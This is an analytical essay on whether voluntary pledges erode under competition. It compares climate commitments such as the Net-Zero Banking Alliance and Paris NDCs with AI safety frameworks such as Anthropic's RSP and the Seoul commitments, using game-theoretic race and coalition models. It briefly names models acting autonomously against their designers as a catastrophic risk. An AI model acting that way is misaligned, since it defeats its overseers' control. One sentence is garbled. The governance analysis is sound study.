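# Whether Voluntary Industry Pledges Erode Under Competitive Pressure: Evidence from Climate Policy and AI Safety

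## What voluntary pledges are and what it means for one to erode

On 7 January 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that had promised to bring the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The bank said in a statement that it would "continue to work independently" (Rives, 2025). On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and removed a promise to pause the development of new models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. The company argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer stopped alone, rivals with weaker protections would set the pace of development.

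JPMorgan and Anthropic had both promised restraint that no law required, and both took a promise back. A list of withdrawals can't settle whether such promises generally weaken when keeping them means losing ground to rivals, because a withdrawal may change little in practice when it is announced, as in both these cases. JPMorgan and the five other large US banks that had just left the net-zero alliance still had net-zero commitments of their own, according to Sierra Club's *Regardless of Net-Zero Alliance Membership, Major US Banks Must Uphold Their Climate* (2025). Anthropic gave up a promise about future safeguards but lowered none of its existing ones, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

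### Promises without a penalty

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a state or a company that carries no legal penalty if broken. By contrast, a state that breaches a treaty duty commits a wrong under international law, and other states can hold it responsible. A law binds a company whether or not the company agreed to it. A contract is voluntary, but once it is signed, each party can sue if the other breaks it. Normally, nobody can sue a bank for breaking a public pledge to decarbonise its lending, or a developer for breaking one to test its models. A company that lies about what it is doing may breach consumer or securities law, but the offence is then the lie rather than the broken pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes AI companies as answering to no outside forum for their safety decisions and revising their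 commitments on their own.

Voluntary commitments can later become legal requirements. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the most advanced AI developers to write and publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the rewrite of its own policy. Companies still choose much of what goes into these policies. Anthropic now keeps one document to comply with these laws, while its rewritten policy is voluntary and goes beyond them.

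A state makes its pledge to other states, with no authority above it, and can pass laws that make its own industries deliver. A firm, by contrast, makes its pledge to the public or to a government that could have legislated instead, and it can lose customers, investors and staff to competitors that promised less.

Climate and AI safety pledges are worth studying together because both tempt participants to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising restraint themselves. A country that keeps burning coal gets the same climate as the countries that stopped. An AI developer that skips two months of safety testing still benefits if its rivals' caution prevents an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry, and it may win their customers in the meantime. Climate also has a longer record, with more than three decades of promises compared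 with about three years for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that immediate economic interests conflict with collective safety in both fields, but adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate competitive consequences.

A further difference seems to me-too arguments what leverage is to debt: it magnifies them.

Excusing oneself by citing rivals' behavior is a weaker argument for climate, because each tonne of carbon dioxide that one country does not emit helps a little whatever the others do. Anthropic claimed in 2026 that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe than no pause. If that is right, a promise to stop building AI is fragile in a way that an emissions target is not. But a company that wanted to be free of its promise would be expected to make the same claim, so the claim needs support from outside the company.

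### The climate pledges

Climate negotiators tried binding targets early, as Bodansky (2021) recounts in *Paris Agreement*, a short legal history for the United Nations. The UN's 1992 framework convention gave developed countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set legally binding limits for those countries, covering 2008 to 2012, with a compliance body that had an enforcement branch. Developing countries took on no new commitments. When negotiators turned to the years after 2012, relatively few countries would accept a second round of binding limits.

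The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement without legal force. Countries chose their own targets, and some described them so vaguely that others could not tell what they had promised.

The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the self-chosen targets and put them inside a treaty. Each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Negotiators had chosen the word "contributions" over "commitments" in 2013 to leave open whether the plans would be binding. More than 180 states submitted plans before the Paris conference began. The tradeoff for such wide participation was that the first plans together fell short of the agreed goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, as the governments acknowledged when they adopted the agreement.

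The Paris Agreement is the leading example of pledge and review, a system in which each party sets its own target and the parties then compare progress. In each five-year cycle, countries file their plans, technical experts and other governments review each country's progress, and all the parties assess how far their combined efforts fall short of the agreement's goals. Countries then file new plans, which should go further than the last.

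In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that preparing, filing and maintaining a plan is an obligation of result, so a country that files nothing breaches the treaty. It held that meeting the target is an obligation of conduct, which requires countries to make best efforts but is "not a guarantee" of success. The Court also limited countries' freedom over the content of their plans, since each plan must be more demanding than the one before and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Four years earlier, Bodansky had classed those two requirements as expectations rather than legal obligations.

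The opinion is non-binding (Foster, 2025, *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*), though courts and governments will probably give it weight. On the Court's reading, a country that tries hard but misses its target has broken no rule, while one that files a target and does nothing to meet it probably has. The number in an NDC is therefore close to a voluntary pledge, although the procedure for setting it is compulsory.

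Making pledges legally binding would not necessarily produce more restraint. Bodansky has argued that legal force can signal commitment and make compliance more likely, but can also lead states to stay out or promise less. Low participation in Kyoto's second round is consistent with that concern.

After the Paris Agreement, companies set their own targets, usually promising net zero emissions by mid-century. Financial firms formed net-zero alliances, whose members promise to cut the emissions they finance as well as their own. The banking alliance started in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to TerraDaily.

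### The AI pledges

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first large set of AI pledges, a common list of promises announced at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, lists them. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Several other promises are to "invest in" or "prioritize" something, with no amount or date, which makes them difficult to break or check.

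Eight more companies joined that September. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action", and an executive order on AI followed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that a later administration revoked the federal safety requirements. The pledges therefore lasted longer than the rules they were supposed to lead to. Other governments also relied on voluntary promises in these years. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identifies the European Union, with its AI Act, as the clear exception.

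At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made a more exact pledge. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. The text allows companies to change their approach later if they publish their reasons. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

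These promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced systems of their day. The term therefore covers different systems as the technology advances. A developer that promised in 2023 to test its frontier models was thinking mainly of chatbots, but the same promise now covers systems that write software and act on a computer for long stretches without help.

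In their own policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks follow "if-then" reasoning. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, then specified protections against misuse and theft must be in place. Under a pause commitment, the developer stops training the model or withholds its release if those protections are not ready.

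Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It named two sources of such harm, deliberate misuse and models that act autonomously against their designers' intentions. The White House list also covered bias, privacy and fraud, so a company can keep its commitments on some harms while dropping its commitments on others.

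### Five forms of erosion

Erosion is the weakening of a pledge after the promiser has made it. It takes five forms:

- Non-delivery: the promise stands, but the promiser does not do what it says. Anthropic once finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, a trivial case but a clean one, which Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's update page.
- Silent lapse: the promiser stops acting on the promise and announces nothing. A bank that set a target for its coal lending and then dropped the figure from its annual reports would be an example.
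- Formal weakening: a less demanding text replaces the old one. In 2025 the banking alliance gave up its requirement that members align their lending with 1.5°C of warming, according to portfolio institutional's *NZBA calls it a day with the end of operations* (2025).
- Added conditions: the promise now depends on an event or on other people's behaviour. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
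- Exit or dissolution: the promiser leaves, or the body that held the promises closes. The banking alliance did close, in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported.

The forms can overlap. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite weakened the text and also tied some commitments to what competitors do. A conditional pledge, one that binds only if others do the same or a stated event occurs, is not always a sign of erosion and may be firm if its author included the condition from the start. OpenAI added its clause in an update to an existing framework, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. The company did say that it would confirm the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, and that it would announce the adjustment.

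A revision is not always erosion either. Under the Paris Agreement, countries are supposed to revise their plans every five years. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, with changes that both tightened and loosened it. In April 2026, Anthropic made the policy stricter by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, the power to approve outside reviewers. In October 2024, it had extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which looks looser, although the company argued that rushed tests were worse tests. In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into force, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to protect against. This narrowed the promise, even though Anthropic said the threat did not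 justify the wider list.

To call a change erosion, then, one needs the original text, the new text and evidence of conduct. The original text is easy to misremember. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, and many readers took the commitment to be unconditional. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency; the second version widened it to cover cases where a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still included a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections. How far the company retreated in 2026 depends partly on whether one compares the new text with the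 headline commitment or the footnote, and on which year's version one uses.

Conduct is the hardest of the three to observe, and it can diverge from the text in either direction. ESG Today's *HSBC Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* reported that HSBC, a founding member of the alliance, was the first major British bank to leave. In its *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025), HSBC called itself "resolute" in its 2050 ambition and said it would update its transition plan later that year. How much the bank then lends, and to whom, is better evidence of its conduct than the exit or the reassurance. A company can also leave the wording of a promise unchanged and quietly stop spending money on it.

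None of this shows why a pledge eroded. The cause may be gains by rivals, but it may also be a change of government, new scientific evidence or poor drafting of the pledge itself.

There are three competing views of what to expect from voluntary pledges. The first is that competition erodes them, because once one company relaxes its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, leading to a race to the bottom. The second is that pledges build cooperation, because public promises let rivals watch one another and raise their standards together. Anthropic says it hoped to start such a "race to the top" in 2023. The third is that companies mostly pledge to do what they would have done anyway, so the pledges' additionality (the conduct that would not have happened without them) is small from the beginning.

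## The case that competition wears pledges down

Suppose that two AI developers have each promised two months of safety testing before they release their next models. If both keep the promise, they split a market worth $100 million and each pays $10 million for the tests. A developer that skips the tests saves that money, releases first and takes $20 million of sales from a rival that is still testing. But each untested model on the market also brings a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an expected cost of $10 million to each firm. One firm's profit, in millions of dollars, then depends on what both firms do:

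| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 40 | 10 |
| Firm skips | 60 | 30 |

A firm earns $20 million more by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip, and each makes $30 million instead of the $40 million it would have made if neither had skipped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would.

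The promise does not change the payoffs in the table. It would stop a firm from skipping the tests only if breaking it cost the firm more than $20 million, perhaps through lost customers or departing staff. Without such a cost, a firm in this game would keep the pledge only if it expected its own untested model to cost it more than $30 million, in which case it would have run the tests anyway. Both firms may break the pledge even if they meant it and still prefer a world in which everyone tests.

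### Barrett's coalition of three

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental agreement if no outside authority could make them. He found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The simplest version of his model, which he also uses in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), needs only school algebra.

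In the model, each of n identical countries gains b from every unit of emissions that any country cuts. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts until the next unit would cost as much as the country gains from it, which happens at b/c units. If k countries form a coalition and maximise their joint payoff, each counts the benefit to all k members and cuts kb/c. Countries outside the coalition still cut b/c.

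In units of b²/c, a member of a coalition of k gets a payoff of k²/2 + n − k. If it leaves, the remaining k − 1 members cut less because they stop counting its benefit, and its payoff becomes (k − 1)² + n − k + ½. The gain from leaving is therefore (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This is negative for a coalition of two, zero for three and positive for anything larger, so no coalition of more than three is stable. The values of b and c don't affect this result because, as Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation*, changing either one raises or lowers the cost and the benefit of membership in the same proportion.

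With ten countries and b = c = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Coalition members | Total cuts | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

Full cooperation gives every country 50, more than five times what it gets with no cooperation. But a country that leaves full cooperation gets 81.5. It saves 49.5 in costs by cutting one unit instead of ten, and it loses only 18 in benefits, because the other nine go on cutting nine units each. Each of those nine has the same incentive to leave, and the incentive disappears only when three are left. Those three raise total cuts from 10 to 16, while full cooperation would raise them to 100. With a hundred such countries, the stable coalition would still have three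 members and would raise total cuts from 100 to 106, while full cooperation would raise them to 10,000.

Barrett's model favors agreements by assuming that members do what they agreed to do, which Barrett justifies by the customary rule that states keep their treaties. But a country that has made only a voluntary pledge can stay in, take credit for the pledge and not deliver. In the ten-country example, a member that promises ten units and quietly cuts only one, while the other nine still cut ten each, gets a payoff of 90.5. It would get 81.5 by leaving openly, because the others would then react. Harstad argues more generally that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, since a defector can expect the rest to keep their promises until they notice.

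The argument so far involves free riding but not competition. An outsider in Barrett's model cuts b/c however much the others cut, and no country loses business to another. Carbon leakage brings competition into climate policy. When one country makes its heavy industry pay for emissions, some production moves to countries that don't. The country's lower demand for fossil fuels also reduces their price, so other countries burn more. A country that acts alone therefore loses business and also pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

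### Why self-chosen pledges invite waiting

In *Negotiating Effective Institutions Against Climate Change*, Gollier and Tirole gave leakage as one reason to distrust the agreement governments were about to sign in Paris. They compared pledge and review to an income tax under which each household decides what to pay. A country with 1% of the world's population bears the whole cost of its climate policy but gets only roughly 1% of the benefit, so left to itself it will promise about what it would do for its own sake, such as closing coal plants that pollute its own air.

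Their more original argument is that pledges can reward delay. If countries expect a later negotiation with binding commitments and payments to bring reluctant countries on board, each country's bargaining position will depend on how dirty its economy is when the talks begin. A country that still depends on coal can credibly say that joining would be ruinous, and so get more money or a larger emissions allowance, while one that has already cleaned up has lost that leverage. If damage accelerates as emissions build up, a country that locks in high emissions also makes each extra tonne more harmful to the others, which pushes them to cut more. On this account, pledges fail to solve the free-rider problem and, by filling the years before the binding negotiation, also give countries a reason to put off cutting emissions.

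Gollier and Tirole also doubted that pledges without commitment would persuade anyone to invest in clean technology, since an investor needs to believe that emissions will still be costly in twenty years. They accepted that the pledges could be useful if they proved ambitious and governments then turned them into binding limits, but they preferred a common carbon price or a shared cap with penalties.

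The argument that parties gain by waiting applies better to bargaining among states than to AI companies. It depends on laggards being able to expect compensation in a later negotiation, and AI developers have less reason to expect such a negotiation.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Defenders of the Paris design hoped that review would make up for the pledges' lack of legal force by exposing countries that promised little or did less than they promised. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether review has this effect with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game for money in groups of five.

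Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero when the group contributed all 100. Contributing a red chip beyond the fiftieth therefore cost its owner €1 and raised every player's expected earnings by about €0.45, so it benefited the group at the contributor's expense. Each player would earn €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if no one contributed anything.

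The groups first chose a collective target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see everyone else's numbers. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

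Grading raised pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grades, though in some cases the difference was only weakly significant. Contributions did not increase significantly when grading came after the pledges or between rounds. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19% higher, which cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but with so few groups a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.112). In every version, the average target exceeded the average pledge, which exceeded the average contribution.

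The most telling evidence for the erosion view is how players responded to free riders in their own groups. Barrett and Dannenberg classed anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. The eleven most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six that failed outright averaged 1.66 each. Willing contributors cut back in the second round once they saw others giving little.

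This is decent evidence that review changes what players pledge more than what they do, and weaker evidence that pledges erode. All four versions included pledges, so the experiment cannot show how the groups would have done without them. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and recommended adding other measures to it rather than dropping it. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) also found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation in the laboratory, although it could act as a safeguard. The Magdeburg game also lacked the competitive pressure that AI companies say they face, because no player could gain by beating another.

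### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled that pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a decade before the first AI safety pledges. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

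A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each win it gains this way is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, adding teams lowers s, because each team is less likely to win and so its own risk-taking is less likely to cause a disaster, while the advantage it gains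 by reducing safety stays the same.

Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that sees the runner-up close behind has to cut its own safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by going lower. More information and more teams do not always add danger, however. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many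 rivals. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

The result about information raises a concern about several AI pledges that promise public reporting on what AI systems can do. But the information in the model is only about capability. The model does not include reports on whether a rival has kept its safety promises.

In a race, unlike in Barrett's model, a losing team's caution protects nobody. This lends some independent support to Anthropic's case against pausing alone, since one developer's restraint can be futile. It does not support the stronger claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. When one of five identical teams drops out in the no-information case, the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 50%, because four teams race less recklessly than five. A lone pause can do harm only if the team that stops is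 more careful than those that continue. That may be true of a particular company, but showing it would require evidence about both the company and its rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend it to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties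 and no limit on speed, so in the model the companies race as hard as before, although the audits may still make them safer.

Gan's figures illustrate how competition could drive the pace, but they should not count as evidence that it does. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition at whatever level would make the companies race at that speed. The model's more interesting result is that if every company published its research at once, nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Knowing only how far along a rival is, however, can make a race worse.

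People do seem to behave somewhat as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a race where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players were no safer with a 90% ceiling than with 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also made unsafe moves more often, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Every pair faced the same degree of competition,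 so the experiment cannot show that more competition produces more risk-taking.

### How a rival's gain reaches a firm

None of these models describes how pressure reaches the people who decide whether to keep a pledge. It can reach them in at least four ways, each of which should leave evidence that an outsider can look for.

Customers are the most direct source of competitive pressure. A bank that refuses to lend to a coal company loses the fees to a bank that will, and a developer whose model refuses more requests may lose users to one whose model refuses fewer. This pressure arises only where customers don't value the restraint. A hospital, for example, might well pay extra for a properly tested model.

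A company's accounts show investors its revenue every quarter, but not the accidents it avoided. A company that depends on raising large sums has to persuade investors that it will remain a leader in its field, and a promise to stop under some conditions is awkward to explain to them. Staff can add to this pressure or resist it. Some researchers want to work on the most capable models and will move to whichever company has them, while others joined because of the safety promises and may leave if the company breaks them.

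Faster releases by rivals can make a pledge harder to keep, even if its text never changes. Two months of testing does little to set a company back when rivals release a new model once a year, but can leave it well behind when they release one every few weeks. A developer could therefore make a promise sincerely, accepting some competitive disadvantage, and find a few years later that the disadvantage had multiplied. Of the four routes, this one best explains why a pledge would erode over time instead of failing at once.

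The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter published after the Seoul summit, concluded that profit motives can wear down safety practices and that companies can break their commitments "without serious repercussions". A commenter with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries objected that breaking a public promise makes a company look untrustworthy to regulators and employees, and can expose it to claims of deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The commenter added that large organisations find it easier to set up a team or procedure than to get rid of one.

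### One-shot play, identical players and no reputation

The reader's objection is to the weakest assumption in the two-firm game, that breaking a promise carries no penalty in itself. A reputational loss of more than $20 million would make testing the better choice. Whether real losses are that large is an empirical question, and they depend on somebody noticing the broken promise. The Magdeburg grades tested reputation alone, with no money attached, and had a small effect on contributions. But those students knew each other only as letters on a screen and would not deal with each other again, whereas a company has to face the same regulators and customers next year.

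Repeated play can also support cooperation, since players can answer a defection by withdrawing their own restraint, but the threat must be credible. Countries that stop cutting emissions to punish a defector also harm themselves, so they will be tempted to forgive the defection and resume cooperating. When Barrett allowed for this in a repeated version of the 1994 model, agreements still achieved little. AI companies are in a repeated game for now, because no single release has ended the contest. If they come to believe that one will, the threat of later retaliation will do less to deter them from breaking their pledges.

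Real players also differ in size and position. Kolstad (2014) found that a country's size does not change its incentive to join a coalition, but that a coalition of large countries cuts emissions more. Differences could matter more in an AI race, since a company with a comfortable lead can take precautions that would put a company in third place too far behind.

The number three deserves little weight. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that the limit varies with the problem, so three countries can be too many in some cases and 200 a small number in others. Actual environmental agreements average 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Large agreements may survive because they require little. Barrett (2013) notes that in two common variants of the model, larger groups can sustain full cooperation only when it is nearly identical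 to what countries would do on their own. Harstad's explanation is more hopeful. If members can respond to a free rider by signing only a short agreement, they will invest less in clean technology until the free rider returns. The prospect of that loss can keep a much larger coalition together.

Barrett's 2013 paper identifies another exception to this pessimism. If everyone knew exactly where a catastrophic threshold lay, and crossing it were bad enough, each country would help avoid crossing it if the others did, and a treaty would only have to coordinate them. This result normally fails when the threshold's location is uncertain, but it holds when the uncertainty is only about how bad the catastrophe would be. AI developers chose the thresholds in their safety frameworks themselves, and nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes catastrophically dangerous. On Barrett's reasoning,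 these thresholds will therefore not keep the companies cooperating by themselves.

### What the view predicts

If competition wears pledges down, we should expect companies to weaken their promises after a competitor releases something better or abandons a similar promise, and companies that are falling behind to do so before the leaders. Promises that sacrifice a lot of revenue, such as pausing development or refusing profitable clients, would go before those that sacrifice little, such as publishing a report. Companies would often stop keeping a pledge before they changed its text, because quietly failing to deliver is more profitable than openly withdrawing as long as nobody notices. Pledges would also last longer in industries with few rivals, and rules that bind every competitor would hold where individual firms' promises do not.

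Other explanations could produce some of these patterns. For example, easy promises would also outlast demanding ones if firms had only ever promised what they already meant to do. The timing and order of retreats are better tests. If a firm kept a demanding pledge after a rival abandoned its own, that would count against the view that competition erodes pledges. So would a wave of retreats that followed an election when no competitor had gained ground.

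## The case that pledges build cooperation

Barrett's model assumes that one country's emissions cuts don't change what cutting costs the others, so those cuts give a free rider no new reason to join in. People who expect pledges to build cooperation dispute this assumption. They argue that the countries and companies that move first make the next step cheaper or more popular for those behind them.

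Some data suggest that pledges build cooperation. If countries mostly free ride, more action by some should lead to less by others. Melnick (2025) found instead that countries' climate actions are positively correlated over time, and attributed this to countries learning from each other's green policies whether such policies are worthwhile. The correlation is only suggestive, because something that affects every country at once, such as a jump in the oil price, could produce the same pattern.

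### Ostrom's polycentric approach

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Elinor Ostrom argued against waiting for a global treaty. In a polycentric system, many units, from households and cities to blocs of states, act independently and adjust to one another within shared rules.

Ostrom's case rested on decades of research into how people manage fisheries, forests and other shared resources. The standard theory predicts that nobody will cooperate unless an outside authority forces them. Ostrom and two colleagues reviewed case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments, and found plenty of free riding but also a surprising amount of cooperation. People cooperated more when they had reliable information, could talk to one another, wanted to be known for returning cooperation, and could see whether others were complying. A public pledge helps meet these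 conditions by showing who has agreed to change, but monitoring is still needed to show who has complied.

Ostrom also argued that some benefits of cutting emissions are local. In 2008 the city of Berkeley, California, began paying the upfront cost of solar panels and insulation for property owners, who would repay it through a special property tax over 20 years. Owners applied for the whole $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes. They stood to save on energy whether or not other cities cut their emissions.

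Schemes designed at the global level can fail too. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and some made more of the gas so they could destroy it. Ostrom cites an estimate that buyers paid over €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

Ostrom accepted that small groups solve collective action problems much more easily than the whole world does, and listed leakage and free riding among the weaknesses of local action. Frontier AI developers are few and deal with one another repeatedly, but they can't see one another's unreleased models, so they lack the monitoring that Ostrom's successful groups relied on.

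### Hale's catalytic cooperation

*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) models how action by a willing minority could draw in the rest. In the standard model, a country's payoff is the value it places on everyone's combined action, minus the cost of its own contribution. Hale adds the private benefit of contributing, such as cleaner air or a new export industry, and lets countries differ in all three. He also assumes that the more countries have already acted, the lower the costs and the higher the benefits of acting.

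Suppose six countries are deciding whether to switch to clean power. Switching costs the first country 100, and each switch lowers the cost for the next country by 12. This example leaves out the benefit to the climate and counts only what each country gains for itself.

| Country | Private benefit | Cost when its turn comes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 2 |
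| C | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| D | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| E | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| F | 30 | 40 | −10 |

Only A would switch if the cost stayed at 100, but five countries switch because it falls. None of them gains by waiting, since at each step only one more country finds switching worthwhile, and the cost stays the same until that country switches.

A small change in one country's benefit can stop the chain of adoption. If C's benefit were 70 instead of 80, C and D would both refuse to pay 76, and adoption would stop at two countries. If A's benefit were 95, nobody would start, even though a loss of 5 to A would allow gains of 15 for the others. A pledge could change that last outcome if A would lose more than 5 in votes or reputation by breaking it, because A would then go ahead and four others would follow. In the two-firm testing game, by contrast, the promise held only if breaking it cost each firm more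 than $20 million, and one firm's restraint did not lower that figure for the other.

Wind power is Hale's best example. California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on research and subsidies for it between 1970 and 2000, while its cost fell by 85%. China and Texas later installed more of it than places with greener reputations. But Denmark's incentives followed the oil crisis, and all three places had begun spending well before the Paris Agreement. The episode is good evidence that early action lowers later costs, but it provides little evidence about whether a pledge can prompt that action.

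Hale argues that besides affecting costs, early action creates companies and customers with a stake in the new technology, who then lobby for more of it and may eventually outweigh the fossil fuel industry. It can also change norms, as when one city's climate target makes such targets seem ordinary elsewhere. Campaigners can hold their own government to an agreed international goal. Hale expects repeated rounds of pledges to capture these changes, because a government may promise more in one round than it would have five years earlier. Countries have raised their targets under Paris, but that alone doesn't show that their earlier pledges caused the increases.

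Hale also thinks flexible pledges survive defections better than reciprocal ones. After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, every other major emitter reaffirmed its commitment. Hale argues that countries had promised what they would do anyway, so one country's retreat gave the others no reason to follow. If that is right, the first round of pledges was stable because it required little, and any real gain has to come from later rounds.

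As Hale acknowledges, the theory is weakest where small contributions achieve nothing until enough parties have made them. The AI race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled is an even harder case, because only the winner's caution protects anyone. In AI, early adoption also makes only some safety measures easier for later companies. A company that publishes a test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon saves the next company from having to invent its own test, but delaying a release for two months can set the fifth company back as much as it did the first.

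### Provisional goals backed by a threat

In *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, Sabel and Victor (2016) begin with the problem of ignorance rather than selfishness. They argue that governments can't bargain over deep emissions cuts when nobody knows which policies will work or what they will cost. A cautious government will prefer deadlock to a promise it might be unable to honour.

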